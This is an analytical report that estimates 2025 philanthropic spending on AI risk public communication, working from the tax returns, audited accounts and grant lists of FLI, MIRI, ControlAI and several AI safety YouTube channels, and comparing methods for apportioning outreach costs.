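In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Manifund infers that Coefficient re-dates or reclassifies grants as well as adding them. The $12 million drop is more than four times the express total, so it could matter to the estimate even if only a small part of it came from communication grants.

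The effect depends on where the entries went. For example, one might have been a $1 million grant for a video series. If Coefficient moved it to the AI fund's 2025 list, the combined communication total would stay the same, but a researcher who saved the two lists on different days might count the grant twice or miss it. If Coefficient changed the award date to 2024, the 2025 total would fall by $1 million, even though the video makers would have received the same amount.

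A grant's amount sometimes changes after it is awarded. Open Philanthropy's earlier page for the Rational Animations grant listed €2.74 million, or about $2.98 million. The later record lists exactly half that amount in euros and notes an update in January 2025. An estimate that still relies on the old page would count twice the current amount. The correction lowers the total for 2024 because the grant was awarded in February of that year.

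New entries can also push a past year's total up. Coefficient adds back-dated grants, so the 2025 lists may still be incomplete.

Grouped entries are another source of error. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* describes two grants totalling $380,800, to the university and another organisation, but gives a headline amount of about $245,000, which is probably the university's share alone. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* combines $7,486,651 of grants from 2022 to 2025 in a single entry with no award date or organisation. Neither entry is for communication, but if Coefficient grouped payments to video makers in the same way, the entry wouldn't show how much belonged to 2025.

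### Grants that last several years

The lists record the full amount of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded. Spread evenly over its term, BlueDot's $25.6 million grant is about $8.5 million a year, and FAR.AI's $6.65 million grant is about $3.3 million a year. Using these annual amounts and counting the other two grants in full reduces the table's total from $37.3 million to $16.9 million.

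Even that could be too high. The previous marketing grant to 80,000 Hours in Open Philanthropy's list was $2.4 million in October 2023, with no others between it and the 2025 grant. The charity apparently made that money last more than a year, and may do the same with the $2.7 million.

Counting by award date also leaves out money spent in 2025 from earlier grants. The Rational Animations grant covers two years from early 2024, so the channel would have spent about $750,000 of it in 2025 if it spent the money evenly. Including that would raise the express total from $2.7 million to at most $3.4 million, since some of the videos are about other topics. 80,000 Hours also received $6.6 million of general support in October 2024 and may have used some of it for AI in Context's videos in 2025.

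These two errors don't cancel out when a funder is growing quickly. Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. If recipients spent each grant evenly over two calendar years, they would have spent about $260 million from these grants in 2025, about a quarter less than Coefficient committed that year.

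## The Future of Life Institute's tax returns and grant lists

FLI runs its own campaigns as well as giving grants, so a grant database can show only part of its communication spending. Its tax return also covers staff and advertising. As of early December 2026, the latest return that researchers can count on finding is for 2024. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* reports total revenue of $21.3 million and total expenses of $17.4 million for that year. Siviq, a site that republishes tax data, has the line items.

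FLI is a public charity, so it files Form 990. Private foundations file Form 990-PF, which makes it easier to tell disbursements from commitments because it lists grants paid during the year separately from those approved for later payment. But unlike Form 990, it has no row for advertising and doesn't divide expenses into programmes, management and fundraising.

### Programme costs (Part III)

In Part III of its tax return, a charity describes its three largest programmes and gives the cost of each. FLI lists education and outreach "via website(s) and media creation" as one of its three, at $3.94 million. This looks like the figure for communication spending that the grant databases lack.

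The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) casts doubt on this breakdown. It lists the same programmes and the same total, to within a dollar, but divides the money very differently.

| Category, 2024 | Tax return | Annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Grantmaking | $8.86M | $8.45M |
| Education and outreach | $3.94M | $2.08M |
| Policy research, outreach and advocacy | $3.05M | $5.32M |
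| Management and general | $1.55M | $1.55M |
| Total | $17.40M | $17.40M |

Outreach spending is $1,859,622 lower in the annual report than in the tax return. That difference is within about $2,300 of the advertising figure in the return, so FLI may have counted its advertising as outreach in the return and as policy work in the annual report. Neither document explains the difference, and the match could be a coincidence.

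If FLI did move the advertising, whether it counts as AI risk communication depends on what the adverts were about. The annual report's policy chapter includes the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, which FLI ran with groups such as ControlAI and the National Organization for Women. Deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people, are a problem with AI tools that already exist, so adverts about them wouldn't count under the definition used here.

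Even the lower figure includes spending on topics other than AI risk. FLI also works on nuclear war and other large-scale dangers, and its podcast and website cover more than AI. The policy row probably contains some relevant spending too, since it includes "outreach".

### Expenses by type and function (Part IX)

Part IX divides the same $17.4 million into rows by type of expense, such as salaries, travel or advertising, and into columns for programme services, management and fundraising. FLI put $15.85 million under programmes, $1.55 million under management and nothing under fundraising.

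The columns in FLI's tax returns help donors see how much the charity spends on overheads, but they don't separate outreach from research. Benjamin Cumming, FLI's communications director, earned $201,500 in 2024. Landon Klein, its director of US policy, earned $202,789 including benefits. Both salaries belong in the row for "other salaries and wages", and probably mostly in the programme column, which also contains FLI's grants for research on nuclear war.

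The advertising row is more useful. It totals $1,861,937, all but $9,914 of it under programmes. But it covers advertising space and services, so it leaves out Cumming's salary. It would also normally leave out the cost of producing a film or hiring a firm to deal with the press, which charities usually enter under fees.

Some of those costs appear in Part VII, where a charity names its five highest-paid outside contractors. FLI paid $1,124,927 to Bryson Gillette for "communications services" and $425,750 to Worldview Studio for design and multimedia production. The other three worked on computer security research, lobbying and strategy, and programme consulting. FLI paid 14 contractors more than $100,000 each, and some of the nine not named could be film-makers or advertising agencies.

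Adding Bryson Gillette and Worldview Studio to the advertising row gives $3.41 million, but this may count some money twice. The five named contractors received $3.81 million, while the professional-fee rows in Part IX total only $3.32 million, so some of the contractors' money must be in other rows or in FLI's prepaid expenses, which rose by $1.5 million during the year. If Bryson Gillette's fee is already in the advertising row, the sum falls to $2.29 million.

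### Domestic and foreign grants (Schedules I and F)

Schedule I lists grants to organisations in the United States. FLI's Schedule I for 2024 has 12 entries totalling $6.29 million, and only one is expressly for AI risk communication. It is a $10,000 award to an organisation called Effct in FLI's Superintelligence Imagined contest, which invited videos, games and stories for a general audience about the risks of superintelligence. The contest's prizes totalled $70,000, including $20,000 for Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*. Much of the prize money may have gone to individuals, who don't appear by name in the return. FLI's grants to individuals in the US came to $125,000 for the year.

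A media grant can also be hidden inside a larger entry. FLI sent $2,470,096 to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for several projects, including the youth advocacy group Encode, the Tarbell journalism centre, a group of former world leaders called The Elders, and university research on nuclear war. FLI's annual report lists $150,000 for Tarbell's reporting grants on "current & future harms from AI". Someone with only the tax return couldn't have separated that amount from the other $2.3 million.

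The two documents also give different amounts for some grants. The annual report lists $1.5 million for the Federation of American Scientists, for an 18-month project, while Schedule I lists $750,000. For the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), the annual report lists $1.85 million and Schedule I lists $1.5 million. FLI probably announced the whole commitment for each grant and recorded only part of it as an expense in 2024. Its accounting policy is to record a grant when it makes an unconditional promise to pay, and to record any conditional part only once the recipient meets the conditions.

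In Schedule F, which covers activity outside the United States, FLI labels each entry as communications, policy, grants or another kind of work. It reported spending $851,547 on communications in Europe, $88,679 in the rest of North America and $35,000 in East Asia and the Pacific, or about $975,000 in all. The Part IX totals already include this money, so it can't be added to them. The return has no similar breakdown for the United States, where FLI may well have spent more.

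FLI also made $1.05 million in foreign grants, including $665,111 in sub-Saharan Africa. Schedule F lists these grants by region, which isn't enough to tell whether any paid for media.

### Lobbying and related organisations (Schedules C and R)

FLI reported $401,201 of lobbying on Schedule C for 2024, up from $89,004 in 2021. All of it was direct lobbying, which means contact with legislators or officials. FLI reported no grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators about particular legislation. This is consistent with $1.86 million of advertising, because an advert that warns that AI is dangerous without mentioning legislation generally isn't lobbying for tax purposes.

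Schedule R covers related organisations, which matter here because much of FLI's money comes from one. In its annual report, FLI describes its 2024 income as "about $85,000" and says the rest of its spending came from its endowment. Its tax return, however, lists $21.27 million of revenue, including $21.05 million from related organisations. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that the Lightcone Foundation, a related organisation, gave FLI $45.2 million that year, about 99% of its income. (This is not the Lightcone that runs an event venue and a discussion forum.) A researcher who counted both Lightcone's grant and FLI's spending would count most of that money twice.

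FLI's executive director also sits on the boards of seven other organisations, including the Future of Life Foundation and Future of Life Action and Research. If one of them paid for a campaign, the cost might not appear in FLI's return. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, received nothing from FLI in 2024 and $457,840 from a related organisation, so FLI's salary row doesn't include the cost of any time he spent on interviews about AI risk.

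Past transfers between these organisations can badly distort a whole-organisation count. FLI's expenses rose from $16.1 million in 2021 to $379.0 million in 2022. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists grants of $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to set up the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both to 2025, which can't be right because FLI spent only $46.2 million that year. Cause IQ, another nonprofit database, shows the Future of Life Foundation receiving the same $25,025,000 in 2022, and only in that year were FLI's expenses large enough to include the Lightcone grant. At least $187.6 million of the 2022 spending was therefore transfers to related organisations.

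The $665 million cryptocurrency gift probably gave FLI far less than that to spend. FLI reported on its tax returns that it lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and another $90.0 million in 2022, and most of those losses likely came from selling the cryptocurrency.

### Filing dates and the 2025 accounts

A charity whose financial year ends in December has until 15 May to file Form 990. It can request an automatic six-month extension, which moved the deadline for 2025 returns to 16 November 2026. The IRS then has to process and release the return before databases can add it.

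Returns can take a year to reach databases. According to Cause IQ, the tax authority received the Future of Life Foundation's 2022 return on 17 November 2023. Cause IQ added it on 30 December, a year after the end of the period it covered. On the same timetable, FLI's 2025 return would reach databases at the end of December 2026. A charity must also give its return to anyone who asks, so a researcher could request a copy from FLI once it has filed instead of waiting for the databases.

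The year on a database page isn't always reliable. Kindora labels FLI's latest filing "2025" and wrongly calls it a Form 990-PF. The grants under that label include all 12 from the 2024 Schedule I and the much older transfers to related organisations. Kindora puts FLI's annual giving at $207.1 million, nearly eight times its actual grants in 2025.

FLI's audited accounts are a better source for 2025. The auditor signed them in June 2026, and they are available through the German parliament's lobby register. Total spending rose from $17.4 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025, of which $26.7 million was grants. The accounts list $5,794,889 for "marketing and communications". FLI's *Finances* page lists the same sum, rounded, under "media and outreach".

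That is about three times the advertising row for 2024, but FLI's advertising may not have tripled. The 2025 row has a broader name and may include payments to communications firms that FLI entered under fees on the tax return. The accounts don't break the row down. They also list $4.4 million of legal and professional fees, which could include more communications work.

FLI has changed the categories in its accounts before. Its original accounts for 2023 showed $9.86 million in grants, but the *2024 FLI Audited Financials* showed $9.20 million for the same year, and the tax return shows $9.45 million. Figures for two years are comparable only if the categories match, so ideally both should come from one document.

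An announced campaign budget could also help check the marketing row. A menu on the Future of Life Institute's *Formation Research* (2025) page lists a campaign called Protect What's Human under communications, but gives no budget. Even a published budget might not match the row, because it could cover two financial years or include staff time that the accounts list under payroll.

### Media grants in 2025

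The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page lists eight grants totaling $7.08 million. The clearest case of public communication is $1 million to HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company. It funds digital content on AI safety, ethics and risks, meant to help the public understand AI's opportunities as well as its dangers. The full grant would count toward the estimate if the resulting videos are mainly about the dangers.

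Another of the eight is for journalism. The Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) entry lists $487,000 for "Unmasking AI", a reporting project on threats from AI and on relations between technology companies and governments. FLI has no editorial control over the project. One of the project's goals is public awareness, but a story about a company's government contracts wouldn't be AI risk communication, so only part of the $487,000 may count.

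The largest grant with a published amount is to IASEAI. It provides $1.95 million for general support, not media, according to the Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) entry. The list also includes a fellowship for people starting careers in European AI policy, a project on AI and family life, and a religious initiative in Utah. These might produce some public material, but it isn't clear from their descriptions how much.

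The page also covers only about a quarter of FLI's grant spending that year. FLI calls the eight grants "some" of its awards and notes that it made many others through requests for proposals, which have their own pages. Two of these other grants went to news organisations in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *CalMatters* (2025) lists $350,000 for investigative reporting on who controls AI, and its *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) lists $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain power. Both grants concern the power of AI companies, a subject that only partly overlaps with the dangers of advanced AI.

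Two other grants fit the definition better but are harder to date. FLI gave $250,000 to get storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) entry. Its *PauseAI US* (2026) entry lists $200,000 for Holly Elmore's group to raise public awareness. Neither grant is on the 2025 page. FLI published both entries in May 2026, but the grants could still have been awarded in 2025, because FLI published entries for some of its 2025 grants as late as July 2026.

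The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes the least financial information about its most relevant programme, the Digital Media Accelerator. The programme's page invites applications from people who make YouTube explainers, TikTok channels, newsletters and podcasts about AI risk. Creators must disclose FLI's support to their audiences, but the page doesn't list grant sizes or recipients. In principle, a researcher could find the creators through their disclosures and ask each of them how much they received. Without that, the best available figure is FLI's stated plan to spend $100,000 a month.

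It is also unclear where these payments appear in the accounts. Most creators aren't charities, so the payments probably aren't in the row for "grants to charitable organizations". They could be under "contracts and awards", which came to $2.0 million in 2025, or already counted in the marketing row.

### Low and high figures

For 2024, the latest year with a return on file, a reasonable low figure is $2.1 million, the outreach total in the annual report. That figure probably leaves out the advertising, some or all of which may have been about deepfakes. The high figure is $4.2 million, the sum of the return's larger outreach total, Tarbell's $150,000 and the $70,000 of contest prizes. FLI could have spent more than that if much of its policy work was public campaigning.

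The audited accounts allow a separate estimate for 2025. The low figure is the marketing row alone, assuming nearly all of it was about AI risk. The high figure adds everything else that might count.

| Part of the estimate, 2025 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | $5.8M | $5.8M |
| Communications staff | $0 | $1.1M |
| Digital Media Accelerator | $0 | $1.2M |
| HITRECORD and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism | $0 | $1.5M |
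| CalMatters, the Bulletin, AI Narrative Project and PauseAI US | $0 | $1.1M |
| Total | $5.8M | $10.7M |

The staff figure is a rough estimate. It multiplies the 2025 payroll of $5.0 million by the share of people on FLI's 2024 staff list with communications, podcast or design titles, which is five of 22. The accelerator figure assumes that FLI spent its planned $100,000 in every month of 2025 and recorded it outside the marketing row. If the money was already in that row, the high figure falls to $9.5 million. FLI also made more than $18 million of other grants in 2025 that are neither on its 2025 page nor in the table, and a few large media grants among them could push the total above $10.7 million.

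## Organisations that combine research, policy and outreach

Some organisations study AI risk, advise governments about it and explain it to the public from one budget. The apportioned count includes only the outreach share of each budget, which can be estimated in several ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a good test of these methods because it publishes detailed accounts and changed its main work within a few years.

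MIRI started in 2000 and spent about two decades on technical research into making smarter-than-human AI safe. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI named "broad public communication and policy change" as its new top priority. Its leaders had grown more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier AI development. In 2025 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list.

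### MIRI's accounts before and after the change

The 2022 and 2023 figures below come from MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024), the 2024 figures from its *Independent Auditors' Report for 2024* (2025), and the 2025 figures from its *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*.

| Year | Research | Outreach | Management and fundraising | Total | Outreach as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
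| 2022 | $3.58M | $0.19M | $1.59M | $5.36M | 4% |
| 2023 | $5.10M | $0.95M | $1.05M | $7.10M | 13% |
| 2024 | $3.25M | $1.76M | $1.47M | $6.48M | 27% |
| 2025 | $1.76M | $3.80M | $2.09M | $7.66M | 50% |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's outreach spending grew about twentyfold in three years, while its total spending grew by less than half. The 2025 total is lower than the $7.72 million in expenses that ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists for 2020.

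MIRI employed 32 people in 2022, according to Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and 28 in 2024, according to MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). But between 2023 and 2025, its spending on outreach salaries rose from $0.38 million to $1.84 million, while its spending on research salaries fell from $3.29 million to $1.28 million.

Part of that shift probably comes from the same people doing different work. Yudkowsky earned $573,477 in 2023, more than MIRI's total outreach salaries that year, so MIRI must have put at least a third of his pay under another heading. By December 2025 it counted him as part of the communications team. If his whole salary is now under outreach, that alone explains a good part of the increase.

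The 2023 outreach figure also includes $200,000 of grants to other organisations, which isn't public communication. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a $200,000 grant to the Center for AI Policy for its work on AI policy and governance. Without the $200,000, MIRI's outreach spending for 2023 would be about $0.75 million.

A search of grant databases for 2025 would miss most of this money. MIRI received $2.3 million in contributions and grants that year and spent $7.66 million. Much of the difference came from older gifts, including $6.1 million that donors had reserved for later use, which became available in 2025. MIRI (2025) says it ran no fundraiser for six years because of major support in 2020 and 2021, and ProPublica lists contributions of $25.8 million in 2021 alone. Counting by grant date would put that money in 2021, when MIRI was still mainly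 a research group, while counting by expenditure puts it in 2025, when the book came out.

MIRI's forecasts are less reliable than its audits. On 1 December 2025 it expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, roughly half a million dollars less than it actually spent. For 2026 it projected $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. That would be a fall in outreach spending from 2025, which makes sense if the book launch was an unusual expense. However, the projection had wide error bars, and MIRI wanted to hire more communications staff.

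### Four ways to set the outreach share

An **all-or-nothing rule** counts the whole budget of an organisation that exists mainly to communicate with the public, and nothing for any other organisation. In 2024 research made up 65% of MIRI's programme spending, so nothing would count. In 2025 outreach made up 68%, so all $7.66 million would count. The estimate would rise by $7.66 million between the two years, although outreach spending rose by $2.0 million.

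The rule's result also depends on how one identifies an organisation's main purpose. Going by MIRI's stated priorities instead of its spending would add all $6.48 million for 2024 to the total. Only a few groups of MIRI's size do public work on AI risk, so one wrong decision could move the total by millions, whereas errors across hundreds of small organisations might roughly cancel out.

**Direct costs only.** Here an estimate includes what the organisation bought for outreach and leaves out staff pay and overheads. MIRI's purchases in 2025 came to $1.65 million:

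- $988,832 for contractors
- $350,208 for advertising
- $162,200 for conferences
- $82,532 for travel
- $68,699 for office expenses

The direct-cost rule has the advantage that each item should have an invoice, but it omits pay, and employees do much of the communication work. In 2024, before the book came out, 91% of MIRI's outreach spending was pay, so its direct outreach costs were only $159,537. The rule would therefore show a tenfold increase in 2025, when MIRI's total outreach spending roughly doubled.

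It would also treat two identical videos differently if one group hired an agency and the other used its own staff. For the 80,000 Hours video described earlier, staff time was about 60% of the cost.

**Staff time.** This method adds a share of pay and overheads to the direct costs:

*Outreach spending = direct outreach costs + (outreach staff ÷ all staff) × shared costs*

Shared costs are those not tied to a particular programme. MIRI's were $5.75 million in 2025, made up of $4.54 million in pay and $1.21 million in overheads such as rent. MIRI put its communications team at roughly seven full-time employees, including Yudkowsky and Soares. Its 2024 tax return lists 28 employees, so if that is the total, about a quarter of the staff worked on outreach. The estimate is $1.65 million plus a quarter of the shared costs, or $3.09 million.

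The staff count of 28 is rough for this purpose because it is a year old and includes anyone MIRI employed at any point in 2024. With 24 staff, the estimate would be $3.33 million.

A bigger problem is that counting staff assumes every employee costs the same. Yudkowsky's pay of $599,970 was 14% of all MIRI salaries in 2024. Outreach made up 48% of salaries in 2025, and using that share instead of a quarter raises the estimate to $4.39 million. Job titles can also mislead. The 2024 tax return lists Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known spokesperson, as chair and head researcher, so classifying staff by title would have put him under research.

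The formula counts managers and bookkeepers among "all staff", so it assigns some of the shared costs to neither research nor outreach. Excluding those employees divides all the shared costs between the two programmes. Outreach then accounts for 59% of the remaining salaries, and the estimate rises to $5.05 million.

MIRI's own accounts put its outreach spending at $3.80 million in 2025. This figure reflects staff time, because management divides salaries between programmes by estimating how employees spend their time. Managers know what the staff do, so they have an advantage over an outsider working from a staff list.

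But MIRI decides what counts as "outreach", and its 2026 budget includes some governance work under that heading. The figure also leaves out management and fundraising costs, and adding a proportional share of them would bring it to $5.23 million. Many organisations don't publish such a breakdown. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements*, for example, divide programme spending only into grants and "other programs".

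| Rule | MIRI, 2024 | MIRI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, by largest programme | $0 | $7.66M |
| Direct costs only | $0.16M | $1.65M |
| Staff time, using outreach's share of salaries | $2.01M | $4.39M |
| MIRI's own breakdown | $1.76M | $3.80M |

The highest figure for 2025 is more than four times the lowest, although all of them use the same audited accounts. The figures based on MIRI's own breakdown and on staff time are much closer together, but this is only slightly reassuring because both rely on MIRI's estimates of how its employees spent their time.

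To estimate an organisation's outreach spending, I would use its own spending breakdown where one exists and the share of staff time spent on outreach where it doesn't. Direct outreach costs are still useful as a minimum. Counting either all of an organisation's budget or none of it is hard to defend for an organisation like MIRI, though it works well enough for a group that only makes videos.

A philanthropic total should exclude the part of MIRI's $3.80 million that was covered by book sales and royalties. MIRI earned $377,593 from these in 2025, up from $6,272 the year before, so donors covered about $3.43 million. MIRI says that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it brought in.

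### ControlAI and small-company accounts in the UK

ControlAI is a harder case because its videos and advertising support its lobbying of legislators. A sponsored video can reach a large audience, as the SciShow episode did, and also help persuade members of parliament. The lobbying campaign may then need staff to write briefings, arrange meetings and produce more videos.

UK accounts are less helpful for such a group than US tax returns. A small UK company can leave its profit and loss account out of the accounts it files with Companies House, the public register, so the public may see only a balance sheet and some notes, including the average number of employees. The filing rules also don't require a company to separate outreach from lobbying. For financial years that began before 6 April 2025, a company generally qualified as small if it stayed within two of three limits: turnover of £10.2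 million, assets of £5.1 million, and an average of 50 employees.

A balance sheet indicates whether a nonprofit spent more than it received, but not how much it spent. If its reserves rise from £0.5 million to £1.1 million, its income exceeded its expenses by £0.6 million, but it could have spent £1 million or £10 million. The number of employees narrows the range a little. Twenty people at an assumed £80,000 each would cost £1.6 million, but advertising and sponsorship could add almost any amount.

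Public statements about a campaign, by contrast, tend to leave out its cost. The SciShow episode's view count, for instance, doesn't show what ControlAI paid. To apply the four rules, a researcher would need to ask ControlAI for its total spending, its payments to creators and advertising platforms, and a rough breakdown of staff time.

The following example shows how the rules would work with that information. Its figures are invented and are not estimates of ControlAI's budget. A campaign group spends £4.0 million in a year: £1.2 million on sponsored videos and adverts, £0.3 million on events for legislators, and £2.5 million on pay and overheads. Ten of its 25 employees work on public communication.

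Direct costs come to £1.2 million. Staff time adds £1 million (two fifths of £2.5 million), for a total of £2.2 million. The all-or-nothing rule gives either £4.0 million or nothing, depending on whether the group's main purpose is to inform the public or to change the law. The organisation's own breakdown can be used only if it publishes one.

The direct-cost rule comes closer to the staff-time estimate for this group than it did for MIRI in 2024, because this group pays outsiders for much of its publicity. It still leaves out almost half of that estimate. The staff-time estimate depends on how the group classifies its ten communications employees. If they spend a fifth of their time briefing legislators, the equivalent of eight people work on public communication, and the estimate falls to £2.0 million.

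None of the four rules excludes spending on other subjects, such as ControlAI's part in the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, so the estimator has to subtract it before calculating the share.

### Should purpose or audience decide?

So far, "outreach" has meant communication with the public. Some people would object that this definition is too narrow, because organisations also write policy reports to persuade people. If a group pays one employee to write a report for senators and another to make a video for voters, and both call for a halt to AI development, these critics would see no reason to count only the video.

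MIRI's description of its strategy supports this objection. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI called its communications work "instrumental support for our policy objective". Its communications strategy describes that objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development. MIRI also published a draft treaty on the book's website to coincide with the book's release. The treaty and the book have the same purpose, so it would be odd to describe one as part of a persuasion campaign and the other as unrelated research.

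By this argument, an estimate should count all spending intended to change what people believe or do about AI risk. For MIRI in 2025, that would include most of the research budget as well as outreach, because its governance researchers work on policies and brief officials. The upper limit is $5.56 million before overheads, and the true figure would be lower because MIRI still does a small amount of technical alignment research.

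This rule has some awkward results. Almost everything an advocacy group does serves its cause, so its outreach share would approach 100% and the apportioned count would become the whole-organisation count. A dollar spent on a paper about how to verify an international agreement on AI chips would count the same as a dollar spent on a television advert. Independent journalism about AI risk might not count at all, because the reporter is trying to inform people, not persuade them. Purpose is also hard to check from outside, because a group and its critics could disagree about whether its research is propaganda or its adverts are education.

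The argument for classifying spending by audience is that the total is supposed to measure how much money pays for what the public hears about AI risk, and few members of the public read technical policy reports. "Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development", one of MIRI's governance publications in 2024, may have influenced officials, but it can't be the reason an ordinary voter worries about AI.

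Under an audience rule, spending counts if it pays for something made for the general public. A researcher can often check this by looking at where the material appeared. US tax law makes a similar distinction between direct and grassroots lobbying. In 2024, MIRI spent $1.76 million on outreach and reported $56,933 of lobbying, none of it grassroots.

The rule should use the intended audience, not the actual one. Otherwise it would exclude a public video that nobody watches and include a policy paper that goes viral. But one product can have two intended audiences. MIRI wrote its book for general readers, but also says that several members of Congress told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. Counting the book's whole cost as public communication overstates the public share a little, but splitting it would require guessing how much of the cost was for persuading Congress.

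The same difficulty affects MIRI's outreach budget. On its tax return, MIRI describes the audience for its communications as newcomers, policymakers and the general public. Its media appearances in 2024 included PBS News Hour, which has a general audience, and the more specialised Machine Learning Street Talk. Soares belongs to the communications team but has also done much of MIRI's work with policymakers. If a tenth of the 2025 outreach budget went on work with policymakers, subtracting that and the book income would leave about $3.0 million.

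That adjustment is small partly because MIRI, according to its later job advertisement, organised its 2025 communications team around making the book launch go well. For 2026 it wanted to reach "everybody" while giving some priority to particular audiences, so its public outreach could become harder to separate out.

The definition used for the 2025 total already classifies spending by the audience it is meant to reach, which also makes the comparison with companies fairer. A total based on purpose would include briefings and policy papers for legislators, so the comparison would have to include AI companies' lobbying as well as their marketing.

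## YouTube channels counted from their own costs

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen asked people who make AI safety videos what the videos cost. Their results, published in September 2025 as *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, cover about ten channels and podcasts. Both have ties to Manifund, where Abramovitch is a regrantor, someone who gives out money on donors' behalf. Manifund had also funded at least one of the creators they rated.

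The study ranks channels by "quality-adjusted viewer minutes" per dollar. Abramovitch calculated these minutes by multiplying the time people spent watching by three scores, for how much the audience matters, how well the video conveys its message, and how much the rater agrees with that message.

Abramovitch counted cash spending such as equipment and editing, plus the time of everyone who worked on the videos. If creators worked unpaid, he generally asked what they could have earned at market rates and added that. He then subtracted income from adverts and sponsors. Drew Spartz, for example, spent $100,000 on all the videos on his channel Species. Abramovitch added about a year of Spartz's time at $100,000 and got $200,000.

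That method suits a comparison of channels, because time and money are both scarce. It needs adjusting for a total of what donors paid.

### Rational Animations

Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, is the most expensive channel in the study. Abramovitch said it spends more than all the others combined. He first estimated its costs from public records, which showed $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy and $0.4 million from the FTX Future Fund. He added about 10% for donors and grants he might have missed, for a total of about $3.5 million.

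The channel then told him that it had received more grants and spent more money than he had estimated, and put the total at $4,395,132. This is 25% above his estimate and 58% above Open Philanthropy's grants alone. About $1.2 million came from grants he hadn't found, so he would have needed to add 38% to the public figure instead of 10%. He doesn't say who gave the rest.

The public figure could also have been too high. Open Philanthropy gave the channel $285,000 in two grants in 2021 and another $1 million in May 2023, according to its page for the 2023 grant. Adding the corrected amount that Good Ventures lists for the February 2024 grant gives $2.78 million, almost exactly Abramovitch's figure. The uncorrected amount on Open Philanthropy's older page would have brought his total to $5.13 million, 17% more than the channel reported.

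The FTX money is uncertain too, because the channel may have had to return some of it. If it did, the unlisted donors probably gave more than $1.2 million.

Adding 38% to every other channel's public grants based on this one case would be risky. Cognitive Revolution relies on sponsorship, and AI in Context's costs are part of a larger charity's budget, so neither has a public grant total to scale up.

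### AI in Context

AI in Context's first big video was about AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. Abramovitch reported that the video cost $126,000, a figure that came from the channel's presenter, Aric Floyd. In December 2025, 80,000 Hours published its own account of the video programme, which put the cost at about $160,000.

Direct costs were about $50,000 in both versions, so nearly all of the difference is in staff time. 80,000 Hours estimates its staff spent about 450 hours on the video. Floyd's staff figure of $75,200 is therefore $167 an hour, and the later figure is roughly $244 an hour. The charity says its total depends on assumptions about how to count staff time, but it doesn't list those assumptions.

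The channel's second long video, about the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", cost about $174,000. Direct costs rose to $64,000 because of Bay Area crew and studio rates, travel and props. The charity didn't ask staff for their hours again and assumed that this video also took 450. Together, the two videos cost about $334,000 at the charity's rate for staff time, or $265,000 at Floyd's.

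Even $334,000 probably understates what the video team cost in 2025. The 450 hours per video equal about 11 weeks of full-time work for one person, and the team also spent time recovering from launches, choosing topics and starting a third video. 80,000 Hours promoted the first video in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people, and doesn't mention what that cost. Spending may well be higher in 2026. By May the charity was recruiting for a senior operations role on the video team, according to 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), and the first video had passed 10 million views.

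### Unpaid time

Nearly everyone Abramovitch asked about AI safety YouTubers named Robert Miles first. Miles has made videos about AI safety for around ten years. Public records showed about $300,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund over three years. Abramovitch assumed that the channel had cost $100,000 a year for all ten years, for a total of $1 million.

Miles replied that his funding couldn't add up to that. He had paid for his early videos himself and only began asking for money in about 2018. He then used an AI research tool, which found about $300,000 in total funding, less than he had expected. He was told that the $1 million was meant to include income he had given up. That income is a cost to Miles, but no donor paid it, so the philanthropic figure is about $300,000.

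Michaël Trazzi, who posts short clips about AI on TikTok and hosts a podcast called The Inside View, raised a similar problem. The study put the cost of his TikTok work at $24,000. He pointed out that he had worked only four weeks on a Manifund grant that paid $2,000 a week, for a total of $8,000.

Abramovitch stood by his method and said the figure should be $26,000. Trazzi had posted his first clip on 15 June, 13 weeks before the calculation, and Abramovitch counted $2,000 for each week. Otherwise, he argued, creators could make their costs look low for a while by not paying themselves. Trazzi then accepted the $26,000 and said his main complaint was about viewing time, which he thought the study had underestimated about tenfold.

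Abramovitch's argument is good for ranking channels, because a donor who wants Trazzi to continue will have to pay him for every week. But the grant had paid for only four weeks of this work by mid-September, so a record of donations should count $8,000.

### Sponsors and paid promotion

The estimated cost of the podcast Cognitive Revolution depends heavily on how its host's time is valued. The host, Nathan Labenz, confirmed that the podcast had spent about $500,000 over a couple of years, half on production and half on his salary. It earned about as much from sponsors and YouTube, so it didn't need donations.

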